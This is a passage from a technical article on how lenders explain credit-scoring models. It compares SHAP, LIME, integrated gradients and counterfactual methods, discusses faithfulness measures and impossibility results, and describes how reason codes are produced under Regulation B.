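The exact formula needs the model's output for every possible group of features, which means about a million groups for 20 features and about a trillion for 40. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. Sudjianto and Burakov's six blocks need only 64 model runs for each person in the comparison group, but many credit models have far more than six inputs.

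*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and Kernel SHAP, a shortcut that works on any model. Kernel SHAP takes a sample of the possible groups of features, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted regression whose coefficients estimate the features' shares. The weights are largest for groups that contain almost none or almost all of the features. The regression would give the exact Shapley values if it included every group, but because it uses a sample, the results can vary somewhat from run to run. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values in conditional terms, but Kernel SHAP assumes that features are independent, so in practice it gives marginal values.

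Credit models often consist of hundreds of decision trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) developed a much faster method for these models, TreeSHAP, in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. It uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through every group of features. Its running time grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the trees' depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, that is about 400,000 steps, however many features the model has.

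TreeSHAP comes in two versions. The original, path-dependent version needs no data besides the model. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went down it. The interventional version estimates marginal values using a background dataset, a sample of people whose data fill in for absent features. This version takes longer as the background dataset grows.

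The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP can give different explanations for two models that always produce the same output. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues at the card company Discover showed this in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), using two equivalent trees that test the features in a different order. For at least 27% of cases, the top-ranked feature differed between the two trees, while the marginal values were identical. They chose the numbers to produce this result, so the 27% doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Still, the leading reason given to an applicant can depend on a detail of the model that has no effect on anyone's score.

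A developer can end up with this version by accident, because the open-source SHAP package defaults to the interventional version if the developer supplies background data and to the path-dependent version otherwise, according to its documentation. The recommended background is only 100 to 1,000 people, so someone has to decide which people to include.

For XGBoost, a popular program for building tree models, the package explains log odds (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) rather than percentages, unless the user changes the setting. The shares then add up to about 0.94 units of log odds, which is the gap between the credit card applicant's 14% and the average 6%. With three or more features, the choice of scale can also change how they rank.

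### LIME

LIME, which also works on any model, relies on a complicated model behaving almost like a simple one near the applicant's record. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the record.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results, with a penalty for using too many features.

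The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. The cost is one model run per copy plus a regression, which is usually modest.

Deciding what counts as close is difficult. The two-feature model has only four possible records. If LIME weights all four equally and applies no penalty, it gives utilisation a coefficient of 10 and the late payment 8, the same as the first Shapley calculation. But its simple model predicts a risk of 18% for the applicant, while the real model gives 20%. If LIME ignores the most distant record (the person with neither problem), the coefficients become 14 and 12. The simple model then matches the real model's 20% for the applicant, but it predicts a risk of minus 6% for the ignored record.

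Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb. They showed that a particular set of weights, used in Kernel SHAP, turns the same kind of regression into a calculation of Shapley values. This guarantees that the shares add up, but it doesn't remove the need to choose a reference point.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. A gradient measures how fast the output rises as one feature increases slightly. The gradient at the applicant's own record can be misleading because the output may have levelled off there. If predicted risk climbs steeply up to 80% credit utilisation and is flat above that, an applicant at 95% has a gradient of zero for utilisation, even though utilisation accounts for most of their predicted risk.

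The method therefore adds up gradients along a straight path from the reference point *x′* to the applicant *x*:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the record moves from the reference point to the applicant. In practice, the software calculates gradients at a limited number of points along the way, so the amount of computation depends on the number of points, not on the number of possible groups of features. The output is again a set of shares that add up to the difference between the two scores.

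If *U* and *D* can take any value between 0 and 1 in the two-feature model, the path from (0,0) assigns 10 points to utilisation and 8 to the late payment, while the path from (1,0) assigns them 0 and 12. These results match the Shapley values, so changing the method doesn't solve the problem of the reference point.

Integrated gradients is of little use for the tree models common in credit, because a tree's output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient methods are more common for images, and they produce some of the heat maps used in hospitals.

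### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would change the decision. It needs the applicant's record, the model, the cutoff and rules about which changes to allow. It tries altered records, discards those that break the rules or leave the decision unchanged, and returns the remaining record closest to the original.

The result of the search depends heavily on the rules about which features can change. Suppose the lender with the two-feature model refuses anyone above 10%. The applicant with both problems would pass if she had low utilisation (6%) or if she had never paid late (8%). A search without rules could return either. But she can't undo a late payment, so a useful search has to hold that feature fixed and return the lower utilisation, which she can reach by paying down her cards. If she had instead received the attribution that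 gave all 12 points to the late payment, she might have concluded that she could do nothing.

Other rules allow a feature to change in only one direction (an account can get older but not younger) or keep linked features consistent, so that utilisation falls when the balance does. Sometimes no permitted change is enough. If the cutoff were 5%, paying down her cards would still leave this applicant at 6%, and the search would return no result.

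"Smallest" also needs a definition. Someone has to decide whether earning £2,000 more is a bigger change than owing £2,000 less, and several quite different changes may be similar in size. The search runs the model once for each record it tries, which can add up when many features are allowed to change. The lender can check the result by running the model once on the altered record to see whether it passes, but attributions have no equally simple check.

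### Building a model people can read

The oldest interpretable model in credit is the scorecard. A developer divides each feature into bands, such as utilisation below 30%, 30% to 80%, and above 80%. Each band gets a value based on how common it is among people who defaulted compared with people who repaid. A regression then sets each feature's weight, the weighted values are converted into points, and the applicant's score is the sum of those points. Explaining a score takes almost no extra computation because the points for each feature have already been calculated.

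The drawback is that each band has the same value for everyone. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that 85% utilisation gets the same value in a clean fifteen-year credit file as in a two-year file with recent late payments. A basic scorecard can't represent the two-feature model above because it can't add eight extra points for people with both problems.

A generalised additive model replaces the bands with a curve for each feature. Newer versions, such as the explainable boosting machine, also include terms for pairs of features. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes how the explainable boosting machine learns. The program fits a small tree to one feature, works out the remaining error, fits another small tree to the next feature, and keeps cycling through the features, sometimes for as many as ten thousand rounds. A validator can plot and inspect the resulting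 curves and pair terms.

Such a model could reproduce the two-feature example exactly, with six points for utilisation, four for the late payment and eight for the pair, and anyone could see how it works. But a refusal letter must still list reasons, so the lender has to decide how to divide the eight points between the two features. Filom and colleagues derive a formula for the marginal Shapley values of these models. The formula splits each pair term between its two features, but the result still depends on the background data.

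Lenders can also apply a monotonic constraint to a complex model, so that predicted risk moves in only one direction as a feature increases. While building each tree, the program rejects any split that would make risk fall as, say, late payments increase. This rules out a model that treats applicants as safer once they have more than six late payments. The constraint does harm if the true relationship changes direction. Sudjianto and Burakov designed a simulation to include such a case, in which a young credit file raises risk for people with low utilisation and lowers it for others.

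A model with monotonic constraints may still have hundreds of trees that nobody can read. The constraints make its behaviour more sensible and its explanations easier to defend, but the lender will probably still need SHAP or a similar method to get the reasons for a refusal.

### How much accuracy interpretable models cost

Researchers usually measure a credit model's accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%.

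Part of the evidence for complex models comes from a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues, who compared 41 methods on eight retail credit datasets. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) summarises the result as a gain of three to five AUC points for ensembles, which combine many models. There is also a good theoretical reason to expect some gain. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance when the outcome depends heavily on interactions among many features. For example, a model that only combines curves for single features with terms for pairs of features can't capture a risk that appears only when four things go wrong together.

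The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Rudin thinks post hoc explanations can mislead, and points to cases in which interpretable models did at least as well as complex ones. Later evidence gives this view some support. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites 2023 tests in which explainable boosting machines performed about as well as XGBoost. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new additive model with interactions on TALENT, a large collection of tabular datasets, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. They also report that the additive structure helped when the test data differed from the training data. That would be useful to a lender whose model has to keep working in a recession,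 but TALENT covers many kinds of tables, so this is only indirect evidence about credit.

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on monotonic constraints. It compares tree models trained on five public credit datasets with and without the constraints, keeping everything else the same. The constraints reduced AUC by roughly zero to 2.9%. The loss was usually below 0.2% on large datasets and greatest, at around 2–3%, on smaller datasets with many constrained features. A 2.9% loss would lower an AUC of 80% by a little over two percentage points.

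These studies compare different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The 2015 gain is mostly the advantage of ensembles over older techniques such as logistic regression. The 2023 tests compare ensembles with a much more flexible kind of interpretable model, and Koklev compares one complex model with another. A lender probably loses some accuracy by insisting on a traditional scorecard, but may lose very little by using a modern additive model.

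It is less clear whether this holds for the largest lenders. Koklev's datasets have between 8 and 64 features. Blattner and Spiess (2023) studied lending tools for FinRegLab in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. Some of their models used hundreds of features from credit reports, to better match what lenders have. More features leave more room for interactions that an additive model would miss. But large lenders also have more data, and Koklev found that constraints reduced performance least where data were plentiful. Even a one-point loss could matter to a bank with millions of borrowers.

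Some developers try to get most of a complex model's accuracy while keeping most of a simple model's interpretability. The hybrid models in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* keep a logistic regression and add a separate, more complex correction for what it misses, so a validator can see how much of each prediction comes from the regression. If the correction is small for nearly everyone, the lender may not need it.

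## When an explanation is faithful to the model

A lender that uses SHAP or a similar tool to explain a complex model needs to know whether the tool describes the model correctly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. This covers only how well the explanation matches the model. If a model refuses an applicant because of a typing error in her income, an explanation that names income is faithful, even though the refusal was a mistake.

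This definition is hard to turn into a number. Researchers have proposed many measures, and these can rank the same two explanations differently.

### Three measures

Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for applicant *x*, such as her predicted risk of default. An attribution *φ* gives each feature a number. A refusal letter only names a set of features, *R*.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the numbers. The tester subtracts a random change *I* from the applicant's record. The attribution predicts how far the score should fall: multiply each feature's number by the change in that feature, then add up the results. Infidelity is the average squared gap between this predicted fall and the real one, so lower is better:

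$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two other measures in 2020, for models that read text. Both test only which features an explanation names. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when the tester keeps the named features and removes everything else. Lower is better, because a small fall means that the named features nearly produce the score by themselves. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the tester removes the named features and keeps the rest, and here higher is better:

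$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R}) \qquad\qquad \text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

To remove a feature, the tester has to replace its value with something else, so these measures also depend on a reference point.

Shanklin and colleagues give a small example in which the three measures contradict each other. In credit terms, with invented labels, an applicant has four problems: high utilisation, a late payment, a short credit history and several recent inquiries. Removing a problem means replacing it with a clean value.

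| Problems present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| All four | 20% |
| All except high utilisation | 8% |
| All except the late payment | 17% |
| All except the short history | 18% |
| All except the inquiries | 19% |
| Utilisation and late payment only | 1% |
| Late payment and short history only | 7% |
| Short history and inquiries only | 6% |
| Utilisation and inquiries only | 5% |

Three explanations each give the four features a number, and name the two with the highest numbers as reasons.

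| Explanation | Numbers, in the order above | Reasons named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | Utilisation, late payment | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | Late payment, short history | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Short history, inquiries | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. A does best on infidelity, which is measured here by removing one problem at a time, because its numbers exactly match the four resulting falls in risk. But A comes last on sufficiency, because utilisation and a late payment by themselves produce a risk of only 1%. B does best on sufficiency, followed by C. C does best on comprehensiveness because removing its two problems cuts the risk from 20% to 1%. A bank therefore learns little from a vendor's high faithfulness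 score unless it knows which measure the vendor used.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure of faithfulness as a combination of three choices. The tester chooses which altered records to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments into a single number:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,]$$

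Here *e* is the explanation, *ν* is the distribution of the comparisons *ω*, *ℓ* is the assessment rule and 𝒜 is the aggregation method. Infidelity uses random changes to the record as comparisons, the negative squared error as the assessment (so higher is better) and an average as the aggregation. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, the record without the named features, and its assessment is the fall in the score.

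Eight published measures can be rewritten in this form without changing how they rank explanations. Some test whether an attribution's numbers predict changes in the model's score. Others test whether the score depends on the named features, or whether those features are enough to support it.

They argue that the measures disagree because a list of features can be read as more than one claim. "Late payment, short history" could mean that the applicant's risk depends on these two problems, or that these two alone would produce it. Testing the model can show whether either claim is true, but not which one the lender meant.

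The purpose of the explanation can narrow the choice. A validator who suspects that a model relies on a faulty data field wants to know whether the score changes when the field does, so comprehensiveness is more useful to them than sufficiency. For American refusal notices, Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to use a reference point close to the approval standard, but no settled way to rank features that hurt an application only in combination.

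This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the disagreements that faithfulness is meaningless. But it doesn't set a pass mark, and two testers could defend different choices for the same notice. The framework also leaves out tests that retrain the model and doesn't yet cover counterfactual explanations.

All these measures also run the model on altered records. As with the marginal version of SHAP, some of these records may be unlike any real applicant's. An explanation can then get a bad score because the model behaves strangely on those records.

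### Why an attribution can be a poor guide to small changes

People often use an attribution to judge what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that these judgments can fail to be more accurate than guessing.

Suppose, for example, that a model predicts risk from credit utilisation alone. The average applicant's predicted risk is 6%, and that of an applicant with 90% utilisation is 14%. The features' shares must add up to the difference, so utilisation gets all eight percentage points, whether the risk curve is rising, flat or falling at 90%. The applicant therefore can't tell from this number whether paying off a little of her debt would lower her predicted risk.

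The theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for additivity. Linearity means that if the features don't interact, each one gets the share it would get if its own part of the model were the whole model.

This also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the reference data include values outside that range. The model must come from a class flexible enough to bend sharply, such as reasonably large neural networks.

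Under these assumptions, the class contains a model for every combination of an attribution and a behaviour near the applicant's value. Income could get exactly the same share in two models, even if higher income lowers the risk in one and raises it in the other. Nobody could tell from the share which of the two models produced it.

The formal result concerns rules that use the attribution to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest success rate among models that do behave that way, and specificity is its lowest success rate among models with a given contrasting behaviour. For every such rule,

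$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin does equally well, with 50% on each.

These are success rates for the worst model in the class, so the theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead people in practice. A rule could fail on a few unusual models and work on nearly all the others. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. They proved that for one family of very simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

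They also ran experiments with neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to guess whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method did noticeably better than guessing.

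It is unclear how far this carries over to lending. One of the tables contained credit applications, but the models were small neural networks, whereas credit models are often built from decision trees. A credit model may also have a monotonic constraint that stops predicted risk from falling as utilisation rises. Nobody then needs an attribution to know the direction of the effect, although predicted risk might still not change near the applicant's level of utilisation.

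The theorem also does not show that attributions give the wrong reasons for a refusal. It can be true that high utilisation added eight points compared with the average applicant, even if this is useless as advice.

A lender that wants to give advice can run the model on changed records instead. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a test of whether changing ten features by up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%. They assume the output can't change faster than the features do, in which case about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the models that are this sensitive, with no false alarms. By the same reasoning, testing a single feature would take only about five runs. Tree models violate the assumption because their output jumps, but a lender can test one feature exactly by trying a value between each pair of neighbouring cutoffs.

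Other researchers have dropped the properties that the theorem relies on. *Prospector Heads* (2024), for example, describes an attribution method for large models in which the shares don't have to add up to the prediction.

Methods also disagree partly because some measure the effect of a small change while others compare the case with a reference point. If the risk curve is flat at 90%, a gradient gives utilisation zero while SHAP gives it eight points, and both are correct. A firm that uses several methods and picks whichever result it prefers hasn't tested any of them. Firms can also deliberately make post hoc explanations misleading, which is a good reason for an outsider to choose the method and the measure.

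### High scores for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley values can rank a feature that had no effect on the outcome above one that decided it.

They define relevance using logic. Some sets of features guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

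Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features.

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both features in a record are 1, the first guarantees an output of 1 whatever the second is, so only the first is relevant.

The Shapley values give the opposite result. If all four records are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Adding the first feature before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while adding it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes average to zero, so the feature that determines the output gets a Shapley value of zero. The irrelevant feature gets 0.25.

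A defender of Shapley values can reply that they correctly explain why the output is 0.25 above average, and that the second feature does affect some of the records in that average. The arithmetic seems right, but a loan officer who sees a zero next to a feature will probably conclude that it didn't matter. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that relevance and Shapley values may measure different things, and answers that a crucial feature can get zero while a useless one gets the largest value.

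Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, measured how often an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value, ignoring the sign, than a relevant one. They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. This happened for at least one input in 61.7% of the functions. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest value for at least one input.

Each function has 16 possible inputs, though, and the problem doesn't occur for most of them. When every input is counted separately, the rates fall to about 10% and 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to any number of yes-or-no features but leaves open how common such functions are. Credit models aren't a random sample of all possible functions, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in lending.

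SHAP software usually estimates Shapley values, which adds another source of error. Huang and Marques-Silva found that the software's ranking of features almost never matched the exact ranking on the models they tested. They calculated the exact values as if every combination of inputs were equally likely, so some of the mismatch may arise because the software used a different comparison group.

The critics have also proposed a correction in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), which changes the quantity that the Shapley formula divides up and outlines a simple modification to the SHAP software. In the version Létoffé and colleagues describe, a group of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. The first feature in the example then gets 1 and the second gets 0, as the critics want.

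Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, focusing on the top five features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about irises to 0 on images of handwritten digits. The choice of definition can therefore matter a great deal, but these results don't establish which ranking a lender should use.

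The correction ignores how far the output moves, so a lender would have to decide what counts as the same output, perhaps the same refusal or a risk within one percentage point. Checking for a guarantee is also slow on complex models, and for these the tool checks only a sample of records.

### Explanations that change when a lender retrains the model

When a lender retrains its model, the reasons it gives for decisions can change even if the model's accuracy doesn't. Correlated features are the main cause. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order.

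If income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and the next a model that relies mostly on the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to both models must change from one to the other, so it isn't stable. Declaring the two features tied would make the ranking stable but incomplete.

This kind of instability is different from unfaithfulness, because a faithful explanation should change if retraining has changed the model. But it is still awkward for a lender if the main reason for a refusal depends on the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run.

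Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose training many models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting ties where the order is uncertain. They report that with at least 25 models, the order of a pair of features flips less than 1% of the time.

This remedy can put the wrong reason in a refusal letter. A lender typically scores an applicant with one model, and income could appear as the reason in the explanation averaged over 25 models even if that model relied on the debt ratio. US law requires the lender to state the factors actually scored. The lender could avoid the problem by also averaging the 25 models' predictions and basing its decision on the result. The averaged explanation would then describe the model in use, because the Shapley values of an averaged model are the average of the individual models' Shapley values.

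The best evidence here on credit comes from *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025). Lin and Wang used records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts from 2005 to train 100 XGBoost models with the same settings but different random seeds. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs between 77.4% and 78.1%. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked 79 features by their total absolute SHAP value across all accounts.

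The rankings agreed closely overall. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.9775. The customer's credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. A two-month payment delay in September, the latest month in the data, came second in 93 of them.

Features further down the ranking moved more. The September payment amount ranked in the top four in 78 models and between fifth and seventh in the rest. One feature from the middle of the table, whether the customer was using revolving credit in August, had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

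These results are reassuring about a lender's top one or two reasons, but less so about the third and fourth. The overall figure also slightly overstates SHAP's stability, because it includes very rare features, such as an eight-month payment delay in April, that ranked last every time. The rankings cover all accounts together, so the order for a single applicant could be less stable. Lin and Wang tested only one dataset and one type of model. They recommend extra scrutiny before a lender uses an unstable feature in a notice.

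Their findings don't necessarily conflict with the 68% figure. A few pairs of features that keep swapping places make a ranking unstable but barely affect a measure of agreement across 79 features.

### Differences between groups

Explanations can be more faithful for some groups of people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested four methods that use a simple model to imitate a complex one, on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the US justice system. The quality of the imitation differed significantly between protected groups. Training methods designed to be more robust narrowed the gap in some settings but not all.

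An average can hide a gap between groups in how often explanations match the model. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to a majority group, and an explanation method matches the model for 95% of that group and 70% of everyone else. The overall figure is 92.5%, but people in the minority are six times as likely to get an explanation that doesn't match. A lender can detect the gap by calculating its chosen measure separately for each group, if it has data on group membership and enough cases in the smaller group.

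Correlated features also make fairness checks less reliable. A validator may use SHAP to see whether a model relies heavily on a stand-in for race, such as a postcode. Caraker and colleagues warn that if the postcode is closely correlated with income, the answer can change with the random seed. The validator could clear one version of the model and flag the next, even though the lender had changed neither the data nor the settings.

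## How a lender produces the reasons an applicant reads

To turn a raw attribution into reasons an applicant can read, a lender has to choose whom to compare her with, group related features, put each group into words and cut the list to about four. Software vendors help mostly with calculating the attribution. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), FinRegLab's study of tools from seven companies, found that most could identify the features behind a refusal, but few offered to turn those features into the reasons on the letter.

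### From the score to a ranked list

The lender chooses the cutoff and the model, which a vendor may have built. After the tool divides the applicant's score among her features, the lender keeps the features that raised her risk and ranks them by how much they raised it. The credit card applicant's income counted in her favour, so the lender drops it at this step and she never learns that it helped.

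The vendor's software can do this arithmetic, but somebody has to choose the reference point. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo describe a common practice of setting every feature at or near its most favourable value. They suggest that a percentile such as the median is arguably more reasonable.

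The bank can also compare an applicant with the nearest point at which the model would approve her, which a counterfactual search finds. But this point is different for each applicant, so the bank may struggle to explain the method to customers. The boundary between approval and refusal is also only an estimate.

### Which comparisons the law permits

The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. It can use the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

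The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. For example, an applicant scores 80 on an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 120. The numbers in brackets show how far she falls short.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 20 | 28 (8) | 45 (25) | 60 (40) |
| Late payments | 25 | 45 (20) | 40 (15) | 50 (25) |
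| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 (5) | 25 (10) | 60 (45) |
| Recent inquiries | 20 | 32 (12) | 28 (8) | 35 (15) |

If the lender gives two reasons, they are late payments and inquiries under the first method, and utilisation and late payments under the second. The applicant might respond to the first letter by applying for less credit and to the second by paying down her cards. The lender can cite the commentary to defend either letter.

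Comparing her with the maximum gives a third pair of reasons, credit history and utilisation. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues (2021) call this method "points below maximum" and describe it as an industry standard in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, a paper from the credit bureau Equifax. The method isn't one of the commentary's two examples, so the commentary expressly approves it only when its results are substantially similar to those of the two examples. Here it shares one reason with the second list and none with the first, and the CFPB sets no test for how much overlap is enough.

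Comparing an applicant's score with the maximum makes more sense for a credit bureau than for a lender, because a bureau's score has no single pass mark. *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (McBurnett, 2019) makes this comparison when it defines reason codes as the top four reasons why someone didn't get the best possible score. But an applicant who wants to know why a lender refused her needs the reasons she missed that lender's pass mark.

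McBurnett and colleagues also argue that an explanation should use only the applicant's own data, which would rule out any method that uses other consumers' records. Regulation B can't require this, because both examples in its commentary use other applicants' averages.

The commentary also assumes that each factor has its own points. In a model with interactions, factors don't have separate points, so the lender needs something like a Shapley calculation to assign them before it can apply either method. The choice of calculation can also change the reasons.

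### From features to printed reasons

A complex model may have several features that measure nearly the same thing, so lenders usually group them. Suppose three measures of late payment add two points each and utilisation adds five. Utilisation comes first if each feature is listed separately, but grouping the late payment measures puts them first with six points. Grouping can also hide a problem, because if one feature in a group adds four points and another subtracts four, the group's total is zero and it disappears from the list.

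Blattner and colleagues report that lenders often group features by correlation or by logic, even when they use an ordinary regression. The lender then gives each group a reason code, either from the CFPB's sample list or in its own words. Broad categories can reduce legal uncertainty, reveal less about the lender's methods to competitors, and be easier to read than technical feature names. They also lose detail, and the researchers ask how much remains when a lender reduces hundreds or thousands of features to four codes.

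The study couldn't test whether the words on the letter describe the features accurately, because the company that supplied the credit data required the researchers to mask some of the feature descriptions, and few of the vendors offered mapping anyway. The results cover only how well the tools identify features.

The lender must then add any reasons that came from outside the model, such as an automatic bar after a bankruptcy. Borderline cases are harder because, when the score doesn't settle the application and a loan officer refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. A tool that explains only the model can't supply the officer's reasons. Lenders told the FinRegLab researchers that producing the final list involves complex analysis and judgment.

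Finally, the lender cuts the list, usually to four reasons at most, although it isn't allowed to omit a principal one. It needn't state how much each reason counted, so one overwhelming reason and three minor ones can look the same as four equal reasons.

### Zest AI's approach

Zest AI builds complex credit models for lenders and explains them afterwards. Its white paper *Model Explainability* (2025) describes proprietary extensions of SHAP, with integrated gradients for neural networks. The company calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain machine-learning models and says that its explanations don't rely on approximating the model. But even exact Shapley values depend on the reference point, so exactness alone doesn't determine which reasons belong in the letter.

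Zest AI groups features into reasons and has published a test of those reasons. The test takes a reason from a refused applicant's letter, replaces the applicant's values for the features behind it with values from approved borrowers, and runs the model again. The reason passes if the applicant's score improves and the reason drops off the list of principal reasons.

In the company's example, Marie has a 58% risk of default, and her letter lists recent delinquencies as the top reason. Setting her delinquencies to zero lowers her risk to 27%, and they are no longer the top reason. The test repeats this with values from other approved borrowers and averages the results.

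The white paper gives results for eight reasons from one real model, but not the number of applicants. On average, scores improved by 15% to 53%, and the reasons fell by 5 to 16 places. This is decent evidence that the named features affect the score, but much weaker evidence that they are the principal reasons, because Zest AI reports no comparison with reasons that the letters left out. Almost any feature that counts against an applicant will pass if the tester swaps in an approved borrower's value.

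Zest AI also cites the FinRegLab study, in which it took part. The best tools in the study all used a version of SHAP, but some tools that used SHAP differently did worse. Blattner and colleagues anonymized the study's results, so a reader can't tell how well Zest AI's tool performed.

### How FICO and Equifax constrain the model

FICO and Equifax restrict the neural network itself, so that the reasons come from its structure. A neural network combines its inputs into intermediate quantities, called hidden features, and combines those into a score. In an ordinary network, each hidden feature may depend on every input, which makes the feature very hard to describe in words.

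*Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (Nalborski, 2025), a FICO presentation, limits each hidden feature to two inputs, or possibly three. It then sorts each input's effect into three states, roughly low, typical and high. Two inputs give nine combinations, and FICO assigns each one a phrase, such as "High # of collections >= $500 and low credit age". Six inputs would give 729 combinations, far too many to write phrases for.

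FICO also trains the network so that only three or four hidden features drive any one score, to match the number of reasons lenders usually give. To explain a score, the software finds the strongest hidden features and looks up the phrase for each one.

Nalborski's example ranks six hidden features by the size of their effect, ignoring the sign. The top three have effects of −3.2, 2.3 and 1.2, so the largest pushes the score in the opposite direction from the other two. A lender using this ranking to explain a refusal would have to remove any hidden feature that helped the applicant, or its letter could list a point in her favour as a reason for refusing her.

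Zoldi and Rahman assigned FICO an earlier patent, *System and method for generating explainable latent features of machine learning models* (2021). In *Deep Dive*, a FICO blog post, Zoldi says customers can either add the hidden features to a traditional scorecard or run the whole network on FICO's platform. The 2025 presentation calls LIME and SHAP "questionable" because they ignore the network's internals, but it gives no figures on how much FICO's own restrictions reduce accuracy.

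Equifax's NeuroDecision is a neural network with monotonic constraints. Each feature affects the score through many paths, and *Explainable AI in practice* (Miller, 2020) describes how Equifax eliminates the negative ones. *Optimizing Neural Networks For Risk Assessment*, a patent application by Turner and McBurnett, describes adjusting the network repeatedly until every feature moves the risk in only one direction.

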